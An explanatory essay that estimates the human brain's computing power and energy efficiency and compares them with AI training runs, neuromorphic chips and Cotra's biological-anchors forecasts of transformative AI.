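Researchers try to estimate the brain's computing power to find out whether a machine that learned as well as a brain would need far less computing power than today's largest training runs use, or far more. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored to limited precision, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast when computers would match the brain. Later forecasters have used them to estimate how much computation training an AGI would take.

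### What the conversion assumes

Neurons don't perform floating-point operations, so nobody can measure the brain's computing by counting them. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in the area is made of steel. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough to do the steel's job, though a cleverer design might need fewer. Carlsmith therefore asks how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do, given the right software.

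This assumes that an ordinary computer can do those tasks, which Penrose denies. It also leaves out the work of finding the software. In machine learning, that work includes training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. One image classifier used about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture, and training it took a billion times as many.

Memory is a separate constraint. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses take up 100 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s but holds only 80 gigabytes, so storing the synapses would take 1,250 H100s. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran an early brain simulation, could not store its 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths, so his program had to regenerate the wiring at every step.

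### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith puts most weight on counting events at synapses:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Many older estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times per second, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for that. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. A single addition can represent a spike's main effect on the receiving neuron's voltage. The upper figure of 100 FLOP for each spike leaves room for complications such as the gradual opening and closing of membrane channels, for which Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP.

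A model of the brain also has to compute when each neuron fires. A simple model of a neuron takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s, and the classic Hodgkin–Huxley model, which simulates the currents through the membrane, takes about a million. For 10^11 neurons, the totals are roughly 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s respectively, both within the range. Carlsmith thinks the computation needed for learning probably falls within it too.

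The range assumes that a synapse needs no computation until a spike arrives. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Today's AI chips waste many operations on zeros, so real hardware may come closer to this higher range.

The other three methods serve mainly as checks:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up a known function | Moravec's 10^9 calculations per second for the retina, times about 100,000 for the whole brain | 10^14 calculations per second |
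| Energy limit | 20 watts divided by the least energy needed to erase one bit | At most about 7 × 10^21 bits erased per second |
| Communication | Speed of signalling between neurons, converted at the ratio found in some computers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s |

The retina is useful for estimating the brain's computation because researchers know roughly what it does and can measure both the light that enters it and the electrical spikes that leave. But it may not be representative of the rest of the brain, and recent artificial networks that predict the behaviour of retinal cells use far more computation than Moravec estimated for the retina.

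The energy method uses Landauer's principle, which Carlsmith discussed with a physicist in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020). Erasing a bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do the equivalent of at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Some computations need not erase anything, so the brain could exceed this bound, but Carlsmith doubts that matching the brain would take more. He did not check the communication estimate, which comes from the research group AI Impacts.

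Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. He consulted over 30 experts, and warns that his choice of experts may have favoured low estimates. Much of their disagreement is about the burden of proof. Some accept a simple model of the neuron until evidence shows that it leaves out something important, while others assume that the cell's full complexity matters until somebody shows that a model can omit it. The obvious test is to build a model of a brain circuit and check whether it does what the circuit does, but nobody knows what most circuits do.

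### Dendrites and molecules

The best evidence for much higher figures comes from dendrites, which can amplify and combine signals before they reach the cell body. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed a seven-layer network, which takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to run. A hundred billion such networks would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. When the team removed the effects of one type of receptor from the model neuron, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

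A network that predicts a neuron's behaviour may do much more computing than the neuron does. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but we couldn't use the hurricane as a supercomputer. Beniaguev and colleagues also expect that a smaller network might be able to predict the neuron. They propose teaching a real neuron a task that normally takes a large network, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, the case for higher estimates of the brain's computing would be much stronger.

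Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith before founding Anthropic, suggested that the shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. Suppose a neuron sums 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each, then applies a threshold that takes 10 more, for a total of 1,010. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own threshold, raises the total only to 1,120. Because dendrites join up like the branches of a tree, there can't be more thresholds than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold. But this limit comes from comparing models that process every input at every moment. Carlsmith's main estimate counts only spikes, which are rare, so recalculating hundreds of branches every millisecond could increase that estimate a hundredfold or more.

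In a 2015 blog post, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers gave a high estimate for the whole brain, about 10^21 FLOP/s. He argued that Kurzweil had relied on outdated neuroscience, and that dendritic spikes make one neuron comparable to a convolutional network with two convolutional layers. He considered his estimate a lower bound because it mostly left out the work of proteins and genes inside the cell, and he concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely.

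Dettmers attributes almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. But he attributes almost all the important functions to the cerebrum, which includes the cortex. If he is right, a machine could have most of what people mean by intelligence with a small fraction of the computation he estimates for the whole brain. A few people have been born without a cerebellum and can still talk and reason, though often with some difficulty.

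The brain's energy use also makes it unlikely that it does the equivalent of 10^21 FLOP/s of useful work. At that rate, it would use only about seven times the minimum energy set by the Landauer limit, whereas Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum. A wasteful simulation of the brain might still need 10^21 FLOP/s.

LLMs also make the higher estimates harder to defend. Running a network takes about two FLOP per weight for each token, so one with a trillion weights can write 100 tokens per second on 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Models using roughly this much computing power now do professional programming and mathematics. They don't do everything a brain does, and they have no body to control, but reasoning evidently doesn't require 10^21 FLOP/s.

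Estimates that include molecules are much higher still. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom calculated in 2008 that simulating the random behaviour of every molecule in a brain would take about 10^43 FLOP/s. Most of this chemistry may be irrelevant to thought. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the neuron sends, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest.

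### A lifetime of computation

A billion seconds is about 32 years. At Carlsmith's central figure, a brain therefore does the equivalent of

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

by early adulthood. GPT-4 took about 21 times as much to train, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took almost 10^27, or a thousand lifetimes, according to Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026). These figures are outside estimates, because AI companies don't publish the details. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such runs, finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

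Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that training Astra occupied 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, at an estimated $2.50 to $3.50 per chip per hour, for a total of $0.5 to $1 billion. At the same rate, a human brain's lifetime of computation would cost about a thousandth of that, or $0.5 to $1 million.

| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Total for 10^9 seconds (FLOP) | Price at Astra's rate |
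|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | $5,000–10,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | $0.5–1 million |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | $50–100 million |
| 10^21 (Dettmers) | 10^30 | $0.5–1 trillion |

Training Astra took more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime, by any estimate in Carlsmith's main range. By Dettmers's estimate, it took a thousandth of a lifetime's computation. The prices cover one successful training run and exclude salaries and failed experiments. The lifetime totals also exclude evolution's contribution.

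### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used numbers like these to forecast when people would be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first used six "biological anchors" to estimate how much computation such training would take with the methods of 2020.

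The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP of one human life. The evolution anchor adds up the activity of every nervous system since the first neurons, most of them in creatures as simple as worms, and comes to over 10^40. Another anchor uses the size of the genome. Cotra put most weight on the remaining three, which imagine training an artificial network that does as much computation per second as a brain. The training then takes

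*C* = *F* × *H* × *D*

where *F* is the computation for each second of the network's experience, *D* is the number of examples it needs, and *H* is how many seconds of experience it takes to find out whether an action worked. With *F* at 10^15 and *D* at 10^12, for illustration, feedback after one second gives 10^27 FLOP. If each example took a year, the total would be 30 million times larger. Cotra gave the six anchors a combined probability of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low.

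Cotra then projected the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. Halving the computation an algorithm needs counts as doubling the compute. If effective compute multiplies by *g* each year, closing a gap of *n* orders of magnitude takes *n* / log₁₀ *g* years. Her median date was around 2050.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's forecast with actual progress. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while her figures implied 3.6-fold. At her rate, growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take 22 years, but at the actual rate it would take 12. She had come close on chip prices and spending. Her largest error was on algorithms, which improved threefold a year when she had expected about 1.3-fold.

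That number came mainly from a study of one image-recognition task, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower still, and admitted that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Later work found much faster progress on harder tasks, where more improvements remained. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, in which AI speeds up research, gave a median of 2043. It gives 2030 with the corrected growth rates.

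Cotra changed her mind well before that post. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be transformative enough, and partly because training might not need such long feedback loops. Alexander expects her dates are even earlier now.

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the whole approach was unsound. He argued that brains and programs use computation differently, so the amount one needs is little evidence of how much the other needs, and that a new method could make the old totals irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such method has arrived and that progress has been measurable in effective compute, much as Cotra assumed. He also finds that her forecast barely changes when it uses only the anchor for a brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days.

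*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues in reply that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. It is too early to be sure she did, because the total will remain unknown until somebody builds AGI. So far, mostly her growth rates have been tested. GPT-4 provided a partial test of the lifetime anchor in 2023, when it passed 10^24 FLOP without being AGI. A lifetime's computation was therefore not enough with the methods of the time, which is the kind of gap one would expect from Yudkowsky's objection.

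Holden Karnofsky defends the anchors more modestly, as bounds, in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The lifetime and evolution anchors can serve as bounds without resembling the way anyone will build AGI. But they are more than 16 orders of magnitude apart, and neither is a strict limit. A method better than the brain's could need less than a lifetime's computation, and repeating evolution's computation might fail to produce AGI if evolution was very lucky.

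### Surplus hardware

If 10^24 FLOP is enough for a learner as good as the brain, a lack of computing power no longer prevents people from building one. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs each month, or about 480 human lifetimes of computation at 10^24 FLOP each. According to Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, the world's data centres hold about 20 million AI chips.

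Researchers call this kind of surplus a hardware overhang. Whoever discovered a learning method as good as the brain's could run many copies at once without waiting for more chips. The number of copies would depend on memory as well as speed. If every chip were an H100, 20 million chips would match 20 million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each. But if each learner needed its own 100 terabytes, the chips would have room for only 16,000 learners. Copies that share one set of weights, as copies of an LLM do, need much less memory, but they can't each keep learning separately. The learners would also need experience, and more chips can't always make gathering it faster.

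The surplus can also be read as evidence that a method as good as the brain's is hard to find. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about a third of the computation a brain does in a lifetime, and companies have used far more to train many models since. If the method were easy to find, somebody would probably have found it by now. Suppose an easy method had a 30% chance of being found each year and a hard one 2%, and that both possibilities seemed equally likely at the start. After four years without success, the probability that the method is easy to find falls to about 21%.

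Such a calculation probably overstates the evidence, because few people have been looking with enough hardware. Running as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime probably cost over $10 million in 2020, and finding a new learning method could take hundreds of trial runs. Most large training runs have also been for LLMs, whose developers already had a method that worked. And if the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, which only the largest training runs of the past few years have reached.

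A method that is hard to find can still spread quickly once someone finds it. The longer the search takes, the more hardware will be available when someone finds the method. Satariano and colleagues report that the number of AI chips is on course to reach 200 million by the end of 2028, so a method discovered then could run on ten times as many chips as one discovered in mid-2026.

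## The brain's energy efficiency

The brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large AI data centre draws hundreds of megawatts. These figures alone don't show which is more efficient, because the data centre may be answering millions of people at once. A fair comparison could use the energy needed for a single operation such as a multiplication, for a finished task such as a written page, or for learning everything a person learns by adulthood. Writers often mix these measures, though a machine can be more efficient than the brain on one and far less efficient on another.

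### Energy per operation

A watt is one joule per second. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, it gets

10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 20 J/s = 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, can do about 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and draws 1,000 watts, so it does about 2.2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. With 4-bit numbers, which are less precise, it does about four times as many operations for the same energy.

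| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Brain's FLOP per joule | Compared with the chip at 16 bits | Compared with the chip at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | Chip about 4 times better | Chip about 18 times better |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | Brain about 20 times better | Brain about 6 times better |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | Brain about 2,000 times better | Brain about 600 times better |

At 16-bit precision, the brain and the chip are equally efficient per operation if the brain does about 4.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is well inside Carlsmith's range. So nobody knows for certain which is more efficient. The chip's figures are also peak rates. In practice a chip often does less than half as much, and the servers and cooling around it use energy too.

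The 4-bit comparison may be fairer, since Tom Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse in a rat's hippocampus stores only about 4.7 bits. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*, counts signals arriving at synapses instead of FLOP. With 0.7 spikes per second and 500 trillion synapses (the paper prints "billion", but the result needs trillions), the brain performs about 2 × 10^13 synaptic operations per joule. Most AI chips fall short of that, some by orders of magnitude, but chips that work with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers have come close.

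### Energy per task

Hard thinking barely changes how much energy the brain uses. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues reviewed brain-scanning studies and found that demanding tasks take only about 5% more energy than rest. An hour of concentrated work therefore uses about 20 watt-hours, only about 1 watt-hour more than an hour of rest. The total is the better figure to compare with a machine that has to be switched on for the job, while the extra watt-hour better reflects the energy added by giving the job to someone who is already awake.

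LLMs made it possible to compare people and machines on the same kind of work. Olin-Ammentorp starts from a conversational speaking rate of roughly 100 to 300 words per minute and counts two tokens per word, which gives 3.3 to 10 tokens per second. At 20 watts, a brain therefore uses 2 to 6 joules per token. Several LLMs running on an Nvidia A10, a modest chip that was already a generation old, used a similar amount or less. On this measure, the usual claim that brains are far more efficient than computers doesn't hold.

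A weakness of the finding is that the comparison allowed any model that scored at least as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model whose writing soon becomes incoherent. Better models are usually larger and need more computation for each token, although better chips offset part of this. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, and few people could read a question and write a good answer in that time.

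Machines compare less favourably with the brain on long jobs, because models now generate a great deal of text that nobody reads while they work through a problem. A brain uses 160 watt-hours, or 576,000 joules, in an eight-hour day. If generating a token takes roughly 2 joules, that is enough for 288,000 tokens. An AI agent that finished a day's programming in 100,000 tokens would use less energy than the programmer's brain, but one that needed 10 million would use about 35 times as much. Including the rest of the programmer's body, which uses four times as much energy as the brain, would reduce that to about seven times.

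Much of the brain's work happens before there is a question for an LLM to answer. Olin-Ammentorp gives the example of a driver who hears an odd rumble from a front wheel after a turn. The driver has to pick it out from the traffic, the weather and the normal noise of the car, and realise that it might mean an expensive repair. The senses can deliver about 2 gigabytes per second, while people's actions carry only about 10 bits per second, so most of the brain's work is discarding information that doesn't matter.

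Much of LLMs' efficiency also comes from serving many users at once. A chip in a data centre reads each weight from memory once and uses it for many users' requests together. A robot in a kitchen handles only its own situation, so it can't spread the energy used to read the weights across many requests. Energy per token is therefore a poor guide to how much energy a machine would need to do a cook's job.

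### Energy for a lifetime of learning

Learning is where the brain does best. Thirty years at 20 watts comes to

20 W × 30 × 8,766 hours ≈ 5.3 megawatt-hours

This includes everything else the brain did in that time, such as controlling the body. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, a 2023 paper by Zador and colleagues, puts the training of GPT-3 at over 1,000 megawatt-hours, about as much energy as 190 human brains use by the age of thirty. Recent runs use far more. If each of the 100,000 chips that trained GPT-6 Astra drew 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, for 90 to 120 days, the run used between 320,000 and 430,000 megawatt-hours, as much as 60,000 to 80,000 brains use by that age.

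This gap in energy use is the product of two smaller gaps. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, training Astra took about a thousand times as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime, and each operation took about 70 times as much energy. Better chips could close the gap in energy per operation, but closing the gap in computation would require a better way of learning. If the brain instead performs 10^17 FLOP/s, training Astra took only about ten lifetimes of computation, and nearly all of the difference in energy use comes from the hardware.

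The energy used to train a model is shared across all its copies. Once copies of Astra do the work of more than about 80,000 people, training Astra has used less energy than training that many people. The brain's advantage in learning matters most for a machine that must keep learning separately from other machines, such as a robot in an unusual workplace.

### Why the brain uses so little energy

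Neurons save energy by staying quiet. Suppose that in each short slot of time a neuron fires with probability *p*. The most information it can send per slot is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A neuron that fires in half of all time slots carries 1 bit per slot, or 2 bits per spike. One that fires in 1% of slots carries only 0.08 bits per slot but 8 bits per spike, because a rare event is more informative. A neuron that hardly ever fired would still be wasteful, because it constantly uses energy to maintain the membrane voltage that keeps it ready to fire. According to Quanta Magazine, this takes at least half of the brain's energy. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey told the magazine that evolution has maximised information per unit of energy rather than information per second. Neurons would send the most information per second at about 250 spikes per second, but they send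 the most per unit of energy below 10. Padamsey says they average 4, and that a spike arriving at a synapse releases its chemical signal only about 20% of the time.

Even a firing rate of 4 spikes per second is probably too high for the whole brain, since electrodes tend to pick up the more active neurons. Lennie's energy budget allows less than 1.8, and Anders Sandberg's, in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), allows at most 3.1.

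Sparse wiring also saves the brain energy. In a standard artificial network, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so ten times as many units per layer means a hundred times as many multiplications. A neuron in the brain's cognitive areas receives input from about 10,000 others, however large the brain is. According to *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026), the energy use of AI chips therefore grows with the square of the number of units, while that of brains grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

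The brain also keeps its memory where it computes. A synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it. Most computers have to fetch weights from separate memory, and fetching a number from another chip can take over a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. In his essay *Brain Efficiency*, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell calculates the energy needed to move the weights of a network the size of a brain. Moving 10^15 bits across 3 centimetres of wire takes about 3,000 joules, so doing this 100 times per second would draw 300 kilowatts, or 15,000 times as much as a brain. The brain sends only spikes over such distances, and it has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses. Data centres reduce the energy per request by using each weight for many requests before fetching the next.

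Slow signalling saves energy as well. The energy needed to change the voltage on a wire is roughly

*E* = *CV*²

where *C* is the wire's capacitance, its ability to hold charge, and *V* is the change in voltage. Chips need a fairly high voltage to switch quickly and reliably, typically over half a volt. A spike changes a neuron's voltage by about a tenth of a volt, and neurons take a thousandth of a second or so to do it, whereas a chip can switch in less than a billionth. Engineers could run chips more slowly and at lower voltages, but they would then need many more chips to do the same work. Silicon is expensive and electricity is fairly cheap, so they have little reason to. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip drawing 1.5 kilowatts uses 15 cents of electricity an hour, a small part of the $2.50 to $3.50 that Infobae gives as the hourly price of the chips that trained Astra.

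How much of the brain's energy goes into computing depends on what counts as computing. *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) counts combining inputs inside a neuron as computation, and counts spikes and the release of chemicals at synapses as communication. An earlier version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. The first draft, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, gives 0.2 watts for computation and over 20 times as much for communication, so the split is sensitive to the accounting. Treating synapses as the brain's multipliers would also move part of the communication energy to computation.

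Levy and Calvert's general picture is still plausible. Their two estimates of how many synaptic inputs it takes to make a neuron fire, 2,000 and 2,500, are close for such different calculations. If they are right, most of the energy the cortex uses for signaling goes into moving information, as it does in many computers. Even a perfect artificial neuron would therefore save very little energy if it were wired up in the ordinary way.

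### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic hardware imitates features of neural tissue, such as sparse spikes or memory placed next to computation. Engineers have built some large systems with impressive claims of energy efficiency, but each claim depends on the task and the hardware used for comparison.

| System | Scale | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's Hala Point (2024) | 1.15 billion artificial neurons, 128 billion synapses, up to 2,600 watts | A made-up network with 90% of its connections removed, fed random noise | Over 1.5 × 10^13 8-bit operations per joule |
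| IBM's NorthPole (2023) | One chip with 224 megabytes of memory | Labelling photographs, against a GPU made with similar technology | 25 times as many pictures per joule |
| NorthPole (2024) | 16 chips | Running a language model with 3 billion weights, against several GPUs | 73 times as energy-efficient as the fastest GPU tested |
| Intel's Loihi 2 (2025) | A language model with 370 million weights | Against ordinary language models on a small GPU meant for robots | Up to three times the speed for half the energy |

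Intel's Hala Point comes near Olin-Ammentorp's estimate of the brain's efficiency, but Intel tested it on a network that suits the machine and gave that network random noise to process instead of a useful task. Matching the brain's 10^14 synapses would take about 800 Hala Points drawing 2 megawatts, a hundred thousand times the brain's power. Intel notes that the machine can run brain-like models up to 20 times faster than real brains, but even at that speed the 800 machines would use about 5,000 times as much energy as a brain for the same work.

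NorthPole has produced the strongest results on practical AI. It doesn't use spikes and borrows only one feature of the brain, which is keeping all of a network's weights next to the circuits that use them, on the same chip. In the language test, the 16 chips generated about 28,000 tokens per second on 672 watts, or 0.024 joules per token, roughly a hundredth of Olin-Ammentorp's lowest figure for people. However, IBM compared NorthPole's energy use with that of the fastest GPU and its speed with that of a different, more energy-efficient GPU, so it didn't beat any single GPU by both margins. The model tested was also small, with 3 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, a model with a trillion would need over 2,000 NorthPole chips. The chip is also designed to run networks, not to train them.

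The energy efficiency of SpiNNaker, a University of Manchester machine made of ordinary processor cores that exchange spikes, depends heavily on the task. In early tests, its chips used between 20 and 110 billionths of a joule per synaptic event. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* (2018) compared the machine with a conventional computer cluster, using a full-scale model of a small patch of cortex with realistic numbers of synapses. SpiNNaker used 5.9 millionths of a joule per synaptic event and the cluster used 5.8. Later that year, James Knight and Thomas Nowotny ran the same model on GPUs, using up to 14 times less energy than either.

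Its successor, SpiNNaker2, has more efficient cores with built-in circuits for neural networks. SpiNNcloud, which sells it, advertises it as 18 times as energy-efficient as GPUs. In 2025 Leipzig University ordered a machine for drug discovery with about 650,000 cores, enough to simulate over 10 billion simple neurons. The same year, Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey, which has over 2 billion artificial neurons and uses about 2,000 watts. These neuron counts are not evidence of intelligence, because a machine can simulate billions of neurons even if no one knows how to connect them usefully.

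Neuromorphic chips tend to do best when inputs arrive one at a time and change little, as in video of a quiet street. GPUs do best on large batches of dense arithmetic, which is how companies train and run LLMs. Current training methods also suit GPUs because researchers have spent years choosing networks that run well on them. A different learning method could favour different chips, but nobody has trained a leading AI model on a neuromorphic machine.

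### A planner that avoids searching

Software can also save energy by doing less computation. Many planning programs search through possible sequences of actions, and with 10 options at each step, a five-step plan has 100,000 possible sequences. In 2024, Christoph Stöckl, Yukun Yang and Wolfgang Maass published an alternative inspired by the idea that animals have a cognitive map, an internal model of how places or situations relate to one another.

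Their planner represents each situation as a list of numbers **s** and learns, for every action *a*, a list **v**ₐ that predicts how the action will change the situation:

**s**′ ≈ **s** + **v**ₐ

It explores at random and corrects its predictions with a simple rule that uses only information available at each connection, so it needs no backpropagation. To reach a goal **s**∗, it picks the available action with the highest score

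**v**ₐ · (**s**∗ − **s**)

which is the action that points most directly towards the goal. On a flat map, suppose the planner is at (0, 0) and wants to reach (3, 1). Going east, (1, 0), scores 3. Going north, (0, 1), scores 1, and going west scores −3, so it goes east and then calculates again.

On a real street map, this could lead into a dead end. The planner does better because it learns to represent each situation as a list of a thousand or more numbers, so two places with a wall between them can end up far apart. On networks of randomly connected places, it found routes nearly as short as the shortest possible. It could also head for goals that were not used in training.

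A planner that uses a cognitive map needs about 20,000 FLOP to choose among 10 actions using lists of 1,000 numbers, whereas an LLM with a trillion weights needs about 2 × 10^12 to write one token. The planner uses a hundred million times less computation, but only on problems it has already mapped. An LLM can plan a wedding or a research project from a description, and nobody has shown that a cognitive map of this kind can do the same. The comparison is still relevant to energy because it shows that the number of operations a task needs depends on the method. A brain may use little energy partly because it takes shortcuts that require fewer operations, a saving that operations per joule doesn't measure.

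### Landauer's limit

Carlsmith's energy method rests on a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer put forward in 1961. Erasing a bit of information must release at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree, and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature, this gives the figure of about 3 × 10^−21 joules that Carlsmith used. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The laws of physics don't let possibilities vanish, so the lost uncertainty has to go somewhere else, and it goes into the surroundings as heat.

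Only operations that destroy information require this minimum energy. A computer that adds two numbers and keeps only the sum loses information, because many pairs have the same sum. If it also keeps one of the numbers, it can recover the other, so the addition has no minimum energy requirement. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) explains that replacing a known bit with another known bit requires no energy in principle, because a machine can swap it with one from a store of spare bits. Engineers call a computer that avoids erasing information reversible, but nobody has built a practical one.

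Some estimates put the brain close to Landauer's limit. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) concludes that the brain uses only 1.26 times the minimum energy for computing and communicating. It assumes that the brain does 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s and erases 128 bits with each operation, which would take at least 2.4 watts, and compares this with the roughly 3 watts the brain uses for signals. This result depends almost entirely on the assumed number of operations. With Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, the minimum would be 0.0004 watts and the ratio about 8,000.

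Measurements of neurons suggest a much larger gap. Sandberg gives 10^−14 joules for one synaptic transmission, enough to erase about 3 million bits at Landauer's limit, although a synapse's strength holds only about 5 bits. Levy and Calvert find that neurons compute about 10^8 times less efficiently than an ideal device. Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, consulted two physicists who agree. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computing is anywhere near the limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert points out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, but adds that some processes inside cells, such as making proteins, are highly efficient.

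The limit also counts against the idea that the brain gets its computing power from ordinary digital computing by individual molecules. According to *Metabolic limits on classical information processing by biological cells* (2021), updating the state of every molecule in a large cell even once per second would take roughly 10^15 times the power the cell has.

### Cannell's case for a slow takeoff

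Yudkowsky has estimated that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the limits of efficiency. If so, engineers who matched the brain could still make hardware about a million times more efficient. Cannell disagrees, arguing that a conventional computer can't do much better than the brain, so reaching human level would already use up most of the possible gains. If he is right, takeoff would be slower, because AI systems would have little room to improve the chips they run on.

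His argument starts with reliability. Heat constantly disturbs a switch, and the chance that it ends up in the wrong state is about

α = *e*^(−*E*/*kT*)

where *E* is the energy holding it in place. At room temperature, a tenth of an electronvolt (1.6 × 10^−20 joules) allows an error about once in 50 times. One electronvolt reduces this to about once in 10^17. Cannell therefore treats Landauer's minimum as useless in practice and takes 0.1 to 1 electronvolt as the real cost of a bit.

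He then assumes that an ordinary wire spends about that much energy for every nanometre a bit travels. He gives the brain 10^9 metres of wiring that carries 10 bits per second:

10 bits/s × 10^18 nm × 10^−19 J per bit per nm = 1 watt

Synapses add a similar amount. They work with varying numbers of charged particles, and small numbers are imprecise because they vary randomly. A precision of β bits needs about 2^(2β) particles, or 65,000 for 8 bits. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, one multiplication takes about 10^−15 joules, and 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second use 0.1 to 1 watt. This brings the minimum to a watt or two, compared with the roughly 10 watts that Cannell thinks the brain uses for computing. He finds that GPUs are also within one or two orders of magnitude of their limits.

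*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes each step. It argues that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and must lose only Landauer's minimum. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally needs at most about 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's method gives about 6,000. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

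Cannell answers that he meant conventional computers, which do lose the energy, and concedes that he should have said so more consistently. Light can carry bits with little loss, but its wavelength is about a thousand times too long for the connections inside a chip. Superconducting wires, which have no resistance, need extreme cooling. His reply is reasonable, but it replaces a thermodynamic limit, which would bind even a superintelligent inventor, with a limit on what engineers can build today, which an intelligence explosion might overcome.

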